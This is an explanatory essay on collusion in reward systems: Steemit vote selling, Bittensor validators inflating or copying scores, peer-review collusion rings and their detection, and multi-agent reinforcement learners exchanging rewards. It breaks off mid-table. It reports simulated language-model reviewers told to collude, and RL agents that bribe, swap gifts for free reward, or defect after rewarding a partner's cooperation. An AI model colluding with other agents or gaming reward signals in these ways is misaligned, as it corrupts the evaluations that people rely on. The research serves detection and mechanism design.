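In May 2019, Steemit's *Improving the Economics of Steem* backed three changes that a user called trafalgar had proposed. The changes took effect together on 27 August.

The first change altered how votes turn into money. *Reward Curve Deep Dive*, by vandeberg, describes a rule that Steemit had dropped in June 2017, under which a post's claim on the pool grew with the square of its votes. Ten units of votes on one post counted as 100, while one unit on each of ten posts counted as only 10 in total. The new curve was similar for small totals and became a straight line for large ones. A self-voter had to concentrate her votes on a few posts, where others would notice, or spread them out and earn less. Small honest authors also earned less. According to Steemit's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?*, posts earning less than 20 STEEM under the old rules would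 earn less under the new ones.

The second change raised the voters' share from 25% to 50% to make honest voting more attractive. If the formula for early voters had otherwise stayed the same, the first voter on a post would have earned as much as from a self-vote once the post reached 4 times her own vote, rather than 16. In a competitive market, the change had little effect on a bot's own revenue. The maximum bids for its $100 vote would fall from $75 to $50, but its income as a voter would rise from $25 to $50.

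The third gave each user a separate allowance for downvotes. A downvote lowers a post's reward and leaves more in the pool for everyone else, but it previously used up voting strength that the user could have used to earn rewards. Users who policed posts therefore lost money by doing something that benefited everybody. *The Economic Theory of HF21's EIP* explains that the new allowance was worth 25% of normal voting power, or about two and a half full downvotes a day.

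Critics doubted the reasoning behind the changes before they took effect. *A serious attempt at repairing the STEEM Economic Improvement Proposal* applied the new split and curve to several weeks of transactions and found that their only clear effect on incentives was to lower the return from using bid bots.

Vote selling did fall. *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared activity just before and after the change, and found that bots cast significantly fewer upvotes and received fewer payments. However, people also cast fewer upvotes and wrote fewer posts and comments, and reciprocal downvoting rose. Li and colleagues attribute these effects to the downvote allowance, but the other two changes began the same day and could have caused some of them.

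In *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) examined Steemit votes from April 2016 to March 2020 and found that about 9% of downvotes were mutual, which they consider possibly retaliatory. Users who wrote about the same subject could also have downvoted each other to increase their own share of the pool. The order and speed of the votes would help distinguish these motives, as they did on eBay, but the 9% figure counts all mutual downvotes together.

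Some of the selling may have changed form. In October 2019, buggedout reported in *NewSteem Onslaught Continues as Vote Sellers Capitulate* that most bid bots had lost over 90% of their income. But the return from leasing out stake had fallen only from about 18% to 16% in a month, and Li and colleagues found no significant change in how much voting power users lent to bots. One reader suspected that sellers now took payment on other blockchains. Another had seen a large bot offer a daily upvote to anyone who lent it stake, which replaces a sale with an exchange of favours. A reply to *Checking in on STEEM's delegation bot holdings*, apparently from March 2025, estimates that such bots owned less than 5% of all stake but controlled about 42%.

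### Bittensor's answer

Steemit relies on users to find bad votes and cancel them by hand. Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to run AI models and other computing services, tries to penalise inflated scores automatically. Its paper *Yuma Consensus* criticises Steemit's approach because a downvote damages a post but does not penalise the voters who inflated its reward.

In Bittensor's original design, the models ranked one another, and each was paid according to the ranks it received. The current network separates work from judging. It is divided into markets called *subnets*, each with its own task, such as translating text or storing files. *Miners* do the task, and *validators* test the miners and publish scores. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), miners and validators each receive 41% of a subnet's new tokens, and its creator receives 18%. Other token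 holders can lend stake to a validator in return for part of its pay.

Miners do not score validators, so a miner cannot return a favour with a vote. But the equivalents of vote selling and self-voting remain possible, because a miner can pay a validator and one person can run both from separate wallets.

The Yuma Consensus algorithm deals with inflated scores in five steps:

1. Each validator divides a total score of 1 among the miners.
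2. For each miner, the algorithm finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support. This is the *benchmark*.
3. It cuts any score above the benchmark down to it, which Bittensor calls *clipping*. Bittensor leaves scores below the benchmark as they are.
4. It multiplies each remaining score by the validator's stake and adds up the results for each miner. Miners share their part of the tokens in proportion to these sums.
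5. Each validator holds a *bond* with each miner, a claim that depends on its stake and its score for that miner. It earns more when its bonds are with miners that the whole group rates highly.

A setting β, between 0 and 1, determines how far clipping also reduces a validator's bonds. At 0 the algorithm calculates bonds from the original scores, and at 1 it uses the clipped scores. At each update, bonds typically move 10% of the way toward their newly calculated values.

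### Clipping an inflated score

Suppose three validators score two miners, F and G. Validator C secretly owns F.

| Validator | Share of stake | Score for F | Score for G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 35% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 25% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Only 25% of the stake supports a score of 0.9 for F, while all of it supports 0.2. The benchmark is therefore 0.2, and the algorithm cuts C's score for F to that level. F's weighted sum is then 0.2 and G's is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625, so F receives 0.2/0.825, or 24.2%, of the miners' pay.

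The next table compares this case with others after the bonds have settled. The miners' and validators' pots are the same size, so adding the two shares shows what C's owner earns.

| | F's share of miners' pay | C's share of validators' pay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| C scores honestly | 20.0% | 25.0% | 45.0 |
| C inflates F, no clipping | 37.5% | 25.0% | 62.5 |
| C inflates F, clipping with β = 0 | 24.2% | 17.6% | 41.8 |
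| C inflates F, clipping with β = 1 | 24.2% | 9.1% | 33.3 |

Without clipping, C's owner gains 17.5 points by cheating. Clipping makes cheating unprofitable because it reduces what C earns as a validator. F still earns more than its honest 20%, because C also gave F's competitor a very low score and the algorithm does not raise low scores.

The result reverses if C holds 60% of the stake and A and B share the other 40%, because clipping favors the side with most of the stake, whether or not it is honest. C's score of 0.9 for F now has majority support and stands. Its score of 0.1 for G becomes the benchmark, so the algorithm cuts A's and B's honest scores for G from 0.8 to 0.1. F receives 86% of the miners' pay, compared with 62% without clipping. With β at 1, C also collects 83% of the validators' pay.

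Bittensor states that the method assumes an honest majority of stake. Even then, the protection weakens when honest validators disagree about quality. In the paper's simulations of 512 participants, honest validators with 60% of the stake could keep that share if honest miners supplied 60% of the real value and everyone scored consistently. When scores varied by 40% around their average, honest miners had to supply 73%, because a ring could more easily hide its favouritism among ordinary differences in scoring.

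### Copying other validators' scores

Paying validators for agreement also rewards copying. If C has no miner to favour, it can skip the testing, submit the scores that A and B have already published, and still earn its full 25%. Copying also gives validators another way to agree without a deal. If many small validators copy a large one, its mistakes or favours can win majority support even though only one validator has made a judgement.

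Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights* refers to a working paper on strengthening the penalty for copying and to a feature called Commit Reveal. Under Commit Reveal, validators submit hidden scores and reveal them later, so a copier sees only old scores. The delay hurts the copier only if the miners' relative quality has changed in the meantime.

Suppose F improves, and A and B raise its score from 0.2 to 0.4 while C still copies the old score. With β at 1 and settled bonds, C's share of the validators' pay falls from 25% to about 21%, but with β at 0 it falls only to 24.7%. If the same miners stay on top of a subnet for months, old scores remain accurate and delay would barely reduce a copier's pay.

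### Who holds the majority?

Lui and Sun of FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, analysed daily records of 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

These figures mix miners with validators, and miners can work with little stake. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet and received 69% of the rewards. The share held by the richest 1% also depends on how many nearly empty wallets there are. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, is less sensitive to them. Its median for validators' stake was 0.06, the value for about 17 validators of equal size. Nine of those would form a majority, few enough to negotiate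 a deal directly. The number of people could be smaller, since one person can own several wallets.

Lui and Sun also argue that Bittensor rewards wealth more than quality. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was about 0.80–0.95, but the rules deliberately pay validators according to stake. For miners, the correlation between reward and "trust" was only 0.10–0.30. Bittensor defines a miner's trust as the part of its score that survives clipping, so a mediocre miner can have high trust if validators agree on its score. The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that good work goes unpaid.

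The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, and the distribution of stake may have shifted since. According to Bittensor's *Implementation of the Yuma Consensus Epoch*, updated in August 2026, the central rule is still that stake-weighted agreement determines what miners and validators earn.

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile to make a majority harder to assemble. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. But the calculation assumes that large holders would leave their stake where it was. A holder could avoid the cap by dividing their stake among many wallets, and could then form a ring alone.

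## Collusion rings in conference peer review

Unlike Steemit, where anyone can vote for any post, a scientific conference decides who reviews each paper, so researchers who want to trade favourable reviews must first be assigned one another's papers.

Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues (2024), in *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?*, describe the usual process at artificial intelligence (AI) conferences. The organisers recruit reviewers from the research community, many of whom have also submitted papers to the same conference. Three to five reviewers score each paper without knowing who wrote it, and the authors do not learn who reviewed it. The reviewers then discuss the paper, and more senior researchers decide whether to accept it.

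### How a bid becomes an assignment

Before the conference assigns papers, reviewers read titles and abstracts and *bid* on the papers they would like to review. They give up nothing by bidding. Software then combines the bids with a score for how closely each paper matches the reviewer's past work, and searches for the assignment with the highest total score.

Bids can outweigh expertise in deciding who reviews a paper. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The software raised a match score between 0 and 1 to a power that depended on the bid, which was 1 for no bid and 0.25 for an "eager" one. A reviewer with a weak match of 0.3 who bid eagerly therefore scored 0.3^0.25, or 0.74, and outranked a reviewer with a strong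 match of 0.7 who had not bid.

Members of a ring exploit this by telling each other which papers are theirs, bidding eagerly on those papers, and giving high scores to the ones they are assigned. Because the papers carry no names, members normally have to message each other to identify them, which makes most rings explicit collusion. But researchers often post their papers online before the review ends or recognise a colleague's topic, so two researchers could also start favouring each other without discussing it.

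### What investigators have disclosed

In 2021, the computer scientist Michael Littman, who had helped organise several large conferences, described a collusion ring in AI and machine learning. Its members shared paper titles, hid their conflicts of interest and bid on each other's work, sometimes from duplicate accounts. They wrote very positive reviews, and some threatened other reviewers by e-mail.

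Littman relied on an investigation by the conference's programme chairs and saw no reason to doubt their conclusions. But Littman did not name the conference, publish the evidence, or report how many people took part and how many papers they got accepted. Outsiders therefore cannot check the case or estimate how common rings are. Littman also mentioned a possible ring in computer architecture and a junior researcher's death that may have been connected to it, but presented neither the ring nor the connection as proven.

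*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a report from another computer science community, where investigators found that reviewers and authors had colluded to bid on and promote each other's papers. In AIhub's *Bad practice in the publication world* (2025), a discussion among AI researchers, one participant argued that cheating is worthwhile because conferences rarely punish it and authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere the next year.

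In an August 2026 letter, AAAI (2026) told its members that it had received reports, with supporting evidence, of people trying to arrange mutual bids outside the conference system. It said that an ethics review was under way but did not announce any findings of guilt. AAAI banned *two-cycles*, in which two authors review each other's papers, when they resulted from mutual bids. It also made the software less likely to create other two-cycles and promised to audit the reviews in any that remained.

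### Planting artificial rings in bidding data

Nobody has published a set of real bids with the colluders marked. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* therefore planted artificial rings in two sets of bids and tested whether standard fraud detectors could find them.

| | AAMAS | S2ORC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 526 | 2,446 |
| Reviewers | 596 | 2,483 |
| Reviewers who were also authors | 398 | 984 |
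| Bids | Real, from a 2021 AI conference | Artificial, matched to statistics from a 2016 conference |
| Authorship | Reconstructed from declared conflicts of interest | Real |

The researchers treated all the original bids as honest. Reviewers at the AAMAS conference could keep their bids out of the data, and the researchers expected any real colluders to have done so.

They drew an arrow from one reviewer to another if the first had bid on at least one of the second's papers. To plant a ring, they picked a group of authors at random and added arrows between them until the group reached a chosen density. They planted 50 rings for each combination of size and density. The detectors had access to the bids and the authorship but not the text of the papers.

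One detector looked for the group with the most arrows per member, which favours large groups. A ring of ten in which everyone bids on everyone else's papers has 90 arrows, or 9 per member. A loose community of 100 researchers with 15% of the possible arrows has 1,485, or nearly 15 per member. The detector performed very poorly because it kept returning groups that were far too large. TellTail, a method that had previously found fake followers on Twitter, did better by comparing each group with what its members' overall activity would predict. Fraudar, a detector built for fake product reviews, searched for groups of reviewers who bid on the same papers.

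The detectors found large, dense rings and missed smaller ones. When ten colluders all bid on each other's papers, the group that the best detector named overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. The overlap is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one, so a detector that named ten people and got five right would score 33%. In the AAMAS data, no detector reliably found rings of up to 20 people with a density of 80% or less.

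Undetected rings still had some success in getting members assigned to one another's papers. In the AAMAS data, a ring of 16 that made 80% of its possible bids had at least one member assigned to 30% of its papers, and 54% of its members had a paper reviewed by a partner. Under random assignment, a group of 16 would be assigned to only about 7% of its own papers. In the S2ORC data, a ring of 14 that made 80% of its possible bids was assigned to 22% of its papers, and 35% of its members had a paper reviewed by a partner. Each paper had three reviewers, so one friendly reviewer improved its chances but did not guarantee acceptance.

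### Why honest specialists limit detection

Researchers in a small field bid on each other's papers because those are the papers they understand. In the S2ORC data, the study found many groups of four honest reviewers who had bid on every paper by the others. No detector that uses only bids can distinguish such a group from a collusion ring of four that bids the same way.

A ring can also go undetected when it is denser than any honest group of its size. In the AAMAS data, no honest group of 8 to 12 reviewers was fully connected, yet the detectors missed planted rings that were. An organiser does not know how large a ring is, so a detector has to rank a fully connected group of ten against a looser group of 40. Better methods might catch these rings. As with the rings on Stack Overflow, though, most groups of researchers who favour each other's work may be honest, so even a good detector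 could flag many innocent people.

The planted rings consisted of randomly chosen authors who usually had little expertise in common, so a conference that compared bids with reviewers' past work might have noticed them. Real colluders are more likely to share a speciality, which gives them an innocent reason to bid on each other's papers.

### Rings with shared expertise

*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated such rings and tracked their bids through to assignments and scores. Language models played 140 reviewers, each based on a real researcher's publications. The models also wrote 100 artificial papers, credited to 92 of those reviewers. Each reviewer bid on the 20 papers closest to their own work, and each paper received three reviews.

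The researchers formed rings of two or three authors whose work was close enough that each had a paper among the other's 20. They then ran the same conference with honest reviewers and with colluding ones. They gave the colluders a list of their partners' papers and told them to place the highest bid on all of them and score them generously, either as high as they could defend or as high as a fair expert plausibly might. The experiment therefore measures what an agreement can achieve, not whether language models would form one themselves.

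| | About 18 colluders | About 47 colluders |
|---|---|---|
| Ring papers that a partner reviewed, honest bids | 29.6% | 28.0% |
| Ring papers that a partner reviewed, colluding bids | 71.8% | 76.9% |
| Partner's average score for those papers, out of 10 | 7.11 | 6.83 |
| Honest reviewers' average score for the same papers | 4.90 | 4.83 |
| Average of all review scores (4.34 without collusion) | 4.47 | 4.72 |

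Even with honest bids, partners, who shared expertise, reviewed more than a quarter of the ring's papers. Collusion multiplied that share by about two and a half. A paper's average score across its three reviews rose by almost 0.9 points if a partner reviewed it and barely changed otherwise.

Collusion changed the conference as a whole much less. An independent language model had also graded every paper, and in the honest conference 23 of its top 30 papers were also in the reviewers' top 30. With collusion the overlap was still between 22 and 23, so an organiser who looked only at the overall ranking would have missed the rings.

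Detectors had trouble because the same people looked suspicious whether or not they colluded. One detector flagged 89 of the 140 reviewers and caught 16 of the 18 colluders, but it had flagged 17 of those 18 in the honest version of the conference. When the researchers counted only the highest bids, TellTail flagged about four reviewers on average, of whom about three were colluders. That filter worked well partly because the researchers knew that every colluder had been told to use the highest bid.

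The size of the effect depends heavily on the assignment rule. The simulation added twice the bid to the match score, so moving from the second-highest bid to the highest added 2 points. The best match score in the data was 0.73, so a top bid outranked any lower one regardless of expertise. A conference that gave bids less weight would probably see fewer captured papers. The simulation also left out the discussion between reviewers, in which honest colleagues could challenge an inflated score.

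### Deals between strangers

Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, found public posts in which researchers invited strangers to trade bids and high scores, even though strangers have less reason than colleagues to trust each other to return a favour. The paper presents three threads, translated and paraphrased, without naming the platform. The threads show that some people make such offers, but not how many deals result.

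Their model divides a deal into four stages:

1. A researcher posts an invitation.
2. The two partners exchange the numbers of their papers. Whoever goes first hands over evidence that the other could report.
3. Each bids on the other's paper, although neither can see the other's bid.
4. If the conference assigns a partner's paper to one of them, that person decides whether to inflate the score.

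The last stage is the donation game, because writing a convincing false review takes effort and risks punishment, while the benefit goes entirely to the partner. If the two reviewers will never deal with each other again, neither has a reason to inflate a score, so neither has a reason to bid, share a paper number or post the invitation. Making publication more valuable does not change this result, because reviewers cannot affect their own papers through the reviews they write.

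Xing and Brian argue that repetition and reputation hold the deals together. Conferences take place several times a year, authors see the reviews of their papers, and an online group can remember who failed to deliver. A deal can then last if

δ ≥ c/b + s/(ρb).

Here c is the loss from giving an inflated review, including the risk of punishment, and b is the gain from receiving one. The loss from using up a bid is s, and ρ is the chance that a bid leads to an assignment. The formula is the earlier c/b threshold with an extra term for bids that don't lead to an assignment.

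Let b be the value of one inflated review. Suppose a false review has a 2% chance of detection and the penalty is 5b, so the expected penalty is 0.10b. In the model, writing a false review takes effort worth 0.40b by hand and 0.08b with a language model. If a bid takes effort worth 0.02b and succeeds 31% of the time, the threshold for sustaining a deal is 0.56 for a handwritten review and 0.24 for a machine-written one. A language model could therefore help less patient partners, or partners less likely to meet again, keep a deal going.

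When two people exchange paper numbers, the one who goes first should reveal a paper only if the chance that the other is genuine is at least L/(W + L), where L is the loss from being reported and W is the value of a lasting partnership. With L at 3b and W at 2.25b, the threshold is 57%. It falls as the partnership becomes more valuable.

The model assumes that authors can tell when a partner has received their paper and scored it honestly, which makes the deals look easier to enforce than they probably are. Reviewers are anonymous, so a partner who gave a low score could claim never to have received the paper. Partners could demand proof of each other's review assignments, but that would create more evidence for someone to report.

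Xing and Brian also simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers, 5% of whom colluded. Simply bidding on each other's papers raised colluders' chance of reviewing a particular partner's paper from 0.3% to 31%. In pairs, each member's chance of acceptance rose from 25.0% to 28.2%. The gain peaked at 4.8 percentage points in groups of four, since members of larger groups competed for the same three reviews on each paper.

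A strategy that combined several forms of disguise got the desired assignment 67% of the time. It displaced 70 honest papers from about 1,500 accepted places. This harmed the researchers who wrote those papers but hardly changed the average quality of the accepted papers, because the replacements were about as good.

No detector scored above 0.322 on *F1*, a measure that is 1 when a detector flags every colluder and nobody else. A detector that caught 168 of the 450 colluders and wrongly flagged 428 honest reviewers would score about that. The researchers allowed each detector to flag 5% of honest reviewers, and the result depends on that limit. When they raised it to 10%, the best score against simple pairs rose from 0.156 to 0.567, but the best score against the disguised rings stayed low.

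No conference publishes the penalties or the value of an acceptance in these terms, so Xing and Brian assumed them. They estimate that 68% of their simulated researchers could sustain deals with handwritten reviews, but the figure ranges from 52% to 87% depending on how much the value of an inflated review varies between people. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its size. The simulated conference also started with colluders in place, so it cannot be used to estimate how often real strangers would become partners.

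### Random limits on assignments

A conference can also make rings less useful without identifying them. Jecmen and colleagues proposed capping the chance that any reviewer is assigned any particular paper. Their software chooses probabilities that give the best expected match within the cap, then uses them to draw the assignment at random. With a cap of 50%, a colluding reviewer has at most a 50% chance of getting the paper they want, however they bid.

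Capping the probability that a reviewer is assigned to a particular paper weakens the match between reviewers and papers. If the cap is one half, a paper that needs three reviewers must have at least six candidates. Suppose the best three each have a match of 0.9 and the next three a match of 0.7. The average match falls from 0.9 to 0.8, which is 89% of its original value. Using data reconstructed from a 2018 conference, Jecmen and colleagues kept 90.8% of the best possible total match with a 50% cap.

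The method can also avoid assigning two reviewers from the same institution to the same paper, where together they could outvote the third reviewer. But finding the best assignment becomes computationally intractable if organisers want separate limits for arbitrary pairs of reviewers.

Conferences have adopted random assignment with a cap on the chance that a reviewer is assigned a given paper. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) reports caps of 50% at a 2021 workshop and 52% at AAAI's 2022 conference. For AAAI's 2026 conference, with 22,495 papers, Cui and colleagues combined random assignment with penalties for two-cycles, in which two reviewers are assigned each other's papers, and for assigning past co-authors to the same paper. The first round kept 97.2% of the best possible match quality and had no two-cycles based on mutual bids, compared with 950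 under the previous method.

Many of the pairs in those 950 two-cycles probably worked on similar topics and had not made a deal. Preventing two-cycles barely worsened the match. In a separate test, removing the two-cycle penalty improved the match by only 0.1%. Bids also kept most of their influence. More than half of the reviewers who had made a positive bid received only papers they had bid on.

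Xing and Brian's simulation suggests that a ban on two-cycles achieves less on its own. It reduced the success rate of simple mutual bids only from 31% to 26%. In most pairs, the partners were not both assigned each other's papers, so there was no two-cycle to remove. If only one partner was assigned the other's paper, the other could return the favour at a later conference. The ban barely affected larger rings. A random cap of 35% cut the success rate from 67% to 31% for the strategy that combined several disguises, while keeping 96.8% of the match quality for honest reviewers.

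Randomness also makes it harder for partners to police each other. If no favourable review arrives, the partner may have skipped the bid or been unlucky. Partners could agree to end the deal after a fixed number of conferences without an assignment. In the simulation without a cap, a limit of three to five conferences would deter cheating and carry at most a 10% risk of dropping a loyal partner through bad luck. With the cap, keeping the risk that low would take a limit of seven conferences, but any limit above five would let a cheat profit. This result depends on the 10% threshold, since partners who accepted a 16% risk could still use a limit of five.

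### Impartial selection

Reviewers also have a reason to give competing papers dishonestly low scores, because doing so may improve their own paper's chances. A selection rule is *impartial* if nobody's review can affect whether their own paper wins. Alon, Fischer, Procaccia and Tennenholtz studied such rules in 2011 for groups that choose winners from their own members.

A simple version divides ten authors at random into two groups of five. Each group reviews only the other group's papers, and the conference accepts the best two papers from each group. An author's scores affect only the other group's results, so an author gains nothing by scoring harshly.

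This protection makes the selection less accurate. If three of the four best papers land in the same group, one of them loses its place to a weaker paper from the other group. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when each person nominates one other for a single prize. Holzman and Moulin proved in 2013 that no impartial rule can then guarantee both that a person whom everyone else nominates will win and that the winner has at least one nomination. Kurokawa and co-authors showed in 2015 that the loss can be small when researchers review a limited number of each other's grant proposals and the funder selects several.

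Impartiality does not stop reviewers from trading votes. Suppose A and B are in different groups, and each has a paper in third place with an average score of 5.5, behind a second-placed paper with 6.0. Each paper has three reviewers, so if B raises the score they give A's paper by 3 points, its average rises to 6.5 and it wins a place. A can do the same for B. The rule is still impartial, because neither person's scores count towards their own result, but both gain from the trade.

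The rule even makes the favour safer. A and B are in separate groups and don't compete, so A can help B without risking A's own paper, whereas in an ordinary contest A might lose a place by helping. The ten-agent pool was impartial in the same sense, because each agent's pay depended only on the votes it received.

Dividing authors into groups blocks some deals. Two people in the same group cannot review each other, and with ten authors split randomly into two groups of five, any given pair has a 44% chance of being in the same group. Organisers could also deliberately put suspected colluders in the same group. With three groups, the first could review the second, the second the third, and the third the first, which would rule out direct exchanges but not rings of three.

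## Reinforcement learners that can reward each other

Some reinforcement learning agents can send reward directly to each other, whereas a dishonest reviewer can help a partner only by influencing a conference's decision. *Reward* is the number that an agent learns to make as large as possible, so an agent that can send it can change what another agent learns to do.

Researchers let agents reward each other because agents that pursue only their own reward often fail to help one another. In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do worse if everyone does so. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two agents score −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, it scores −3 and the other scores 0. Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own score by 1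 and raises its partner's by 2, which makes this the donation game with c = 1 and b = 2. If A transfers 1.5 of its reward to B whenever B cooperates, both end up 0.5 better off than if B defects.

### Gifts as an extra action

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried the simplest design, in which sending a gift is one more action an agent can choose. They used a game called Harvest, where ten agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and if agents strip a patch bare, it stays empty until the episode ends. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, or a gift beam that splits 1 point among all the agents in front of it.

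Lupu and Precup compared three ways to pay for gifts:

- **Zero-sum:** the sender loses 1 point for each gift.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent starts an episode with 40 points that it can only give away.
- **Replenishable budget:** an agent gets 1 point to give away for every two apples it collects.

Each agent saw only a limited area in front of it and could not tell the other agents apart. It learned through Q-learning with a neural network, so it would keep giving only if its gifts led to more reward for itself later.

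Agents with either budget, or with no gifts, learned to strip the apples, and their returns collapsed between roughly the 1,500th and 3,500th training episodes. The zero-sum agents' returns dipped only slightly, and they reached their best results nearly 2,000 episodes before the rest.

Generosity explains only part of this. Agents sometimes act at random during training, and a zero-sum agent lost a point if it made a random gift while another agent stood in front of it. Removing other agents prevented that loss, so zero-sum agents learned early to aim the removal beam. This later helped them protect the apples by reducing the number of pickers. When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams, the zero-sum agents still became greedy more slowly than the others, which suggests that gifts had also encouraged restraint.

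Gifts faded away under all three rules. An agent did best by accepting gifts and sending none. Because the agents looked alike, none could repay a particular giver or stop giving to one that never gave back.

### Rewards that anticipate learning

It is hard for an ordinary learner to discover that a gift is worth sending, because the recipient may change its behaviour only many episodes later. Yang and colleagues gave each agent a separate *incentive function*, a neural network that observes the agent's surroundings and everyone else's actions and sets a reward for each of the other agents. Training repeats four steps:

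1. The agents play an episode and receive rewards from the game and from each other.
2. Each agent updates its behaviour to increase the sum of the two.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated behaviour.
4. Each sender calculates how different rewards would have changed the recipients' updates, and how those changes would have affected its own score in the game. It then adjusts its incentive function to raise that score.

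Step 4 uses the chain rule. For a sender i, the effect of its incentive settings η_i on its game score J_i is

∂J_i/∂η_i = Σ_j (∂θ_j/∂η_i) × (∂J_i/∂θ_j),

where θ_j describes recipient j's behaviour after the update. The first factor is how far the reward changes what j learns, and the second is how much that change helps the sender. The basic method requires access to the other agents' settings, but Yang and colleagues also tested a version that estimates them from observed behaviour.

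In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent becomes more likely to cooperate once the reward it gets from the other agent for cooperating exceeds the reward for defecting by more than 1. Yang and colleagues proved that two agents with exact updates converge to mutual cooperation, and in 20 runs with approximate updates the agents came close to it. But when one agent had an incentive function and the other was an ordinary learner, the first rewarded the second for cooperating and then defected itself.

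The method also worked in Escape Room, where one agent must pull a lever so that another can leave through a door, and in Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. In Cleanup, one agent learned to clean while the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner for its work, without receiving any reward from the cleaner.

The penalty for giving these rewards depended on the game. Yang and colleagues multiplied the total a sender gave by a coefficient α and subtracted the result from the objective of the incentive function, but not from the reward that the sender's behaviour earned. The coefficient was 1 in Escape Room, so the full amount was subtracted. It was 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.0001 in Cleanup, where only 0.0002 was subtracted for a reward of 2. The researchers warned that too large an α could drive rewards to zero before recipients learned from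 them, and that without a penalty, agents might give rewards that served no purpose.

The incentive function is trained to raise the sender's score in the game, not the rewards the sender gets back, which helps guard against agents swapping rewards. Even so, the rewards in Cleanup became less accurate. After 40,000 episodes, the apple picker also rewarded a test agent that fired the cleaning beam and missed the waste. Yang and colleagues suspect that its incentive function no longer distinguished hits from misses because its regular partner by then rarely missed.

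### Acknowledgement tokens

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, proposed a method called MATE, in which agents can also answer a reward. After every step of the game:

1. An agent checks whether its latest result is at least as good as expected, based on either its average reward so far or its prediction of future reward.
2. If so, it sends a token worth x to each neighbour.
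3. A neighbour adds x to its own latest reward and makes the same check. It replies with +x if the result passes and −x if it does not.
4. Each agent adds the largest token and the lowest reply it received to its reward from the game.

Sending a token takes nothing from the sender's own reward. Agents need to know only their own rewards, observations and messages, and they learn through an ordinary *policy gradient* update, which makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Phan and colleagues tested MATE in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Harvest and Coin, a game in which taking a coin of another agent's colour makes that agent lose 2 points. They found more cooperation than with earlier peer-reward methods.

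The negative reply lets an exploited agent punish its partner. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified payoff table for the method. With x = 1, two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma each score +1 instead of −1, while a lone defector scores −1 instead of 0. Cooperation becomes the better choice against a cooperator, but the two cooperators' combined score also rises from −2 to +2, although they earn no more from the game itself.

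A token shows only that the sender did as well as it expected, whatever the recipient did. Two agents that have settled into mutual defection get what they expect, so the rule would let them exchange tokens too. The tokens would then raise their expectations, making the exchange harder to continue. Phan and colleagues limited each agent's gain to 2x per step, partly to discourage agents from becoming "lazy", and warned that very large tokens could let one agent "bribe" the rest.

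### Free gifts and paid gifts

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that gifts in these experiments are reward signals, not resources that agents need for the task. A designer can therefore let agents create them from nothing. Suppose two agents can each earn 6 points a round from useful work. The table compares a budget of 10 points that agents can give away without losing any of their own, a budget of 1 point for every 2 earned through work, and gifts of up to 10 points deducted from the sender's own points.

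| | Free budget | Budget earned through work | Sender pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work and send no gifts | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| Both work and swap all their gifts | 16 each | 9 each | 6 each |
| Both stop working and only swap gifts | 10 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Both work, but only A gives | A 6, B 16 | A 6, B 9 | A −4, B 16 |

When agents get a gift budget for free, two idle agents that swap gifts outscore two honest workers. Lupu and Precup noted the risk that a large enough budget could draw agents away from the rewards of the task. If agents have to earn their budget by working, gifts still inflate their scores, but only in proportion to the work they do.

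The threshold for exchanging favours, δ ≥ c/b, gives the same result. The sender's loss, c, is 0 for a free gift and equals the recipient's gain, b, when the full gift is deducted from the sender's own reward, so only free gifts can sustain an exchange on their own.

Gifts that are deducted from the giver's own reward can still be useful when they depend on what the recipient does. If the two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma each give the other 1.5 for cooperating, the gifts cancel out, but an agent that defects doesn't receive one. Both therefore cooperate and score −1 instead of −2. Agents can also share a fraction of what they earn, as in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024). If A earns 6 and B earns 2, and each gives half to the other, both end up with 4. The total is still 8, but each agent now gains when the other earns more.

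In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) used three two-player games to compare gifts deducted from the giver's own points with gifts drawn from a fixed free budget. They used Q-learning agents built from simulated quantum circuits and ran each version 15 times. Each gift was worth 1 point, and the free budget was 10 points per 50-round episode.

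| Game | Sender pays | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
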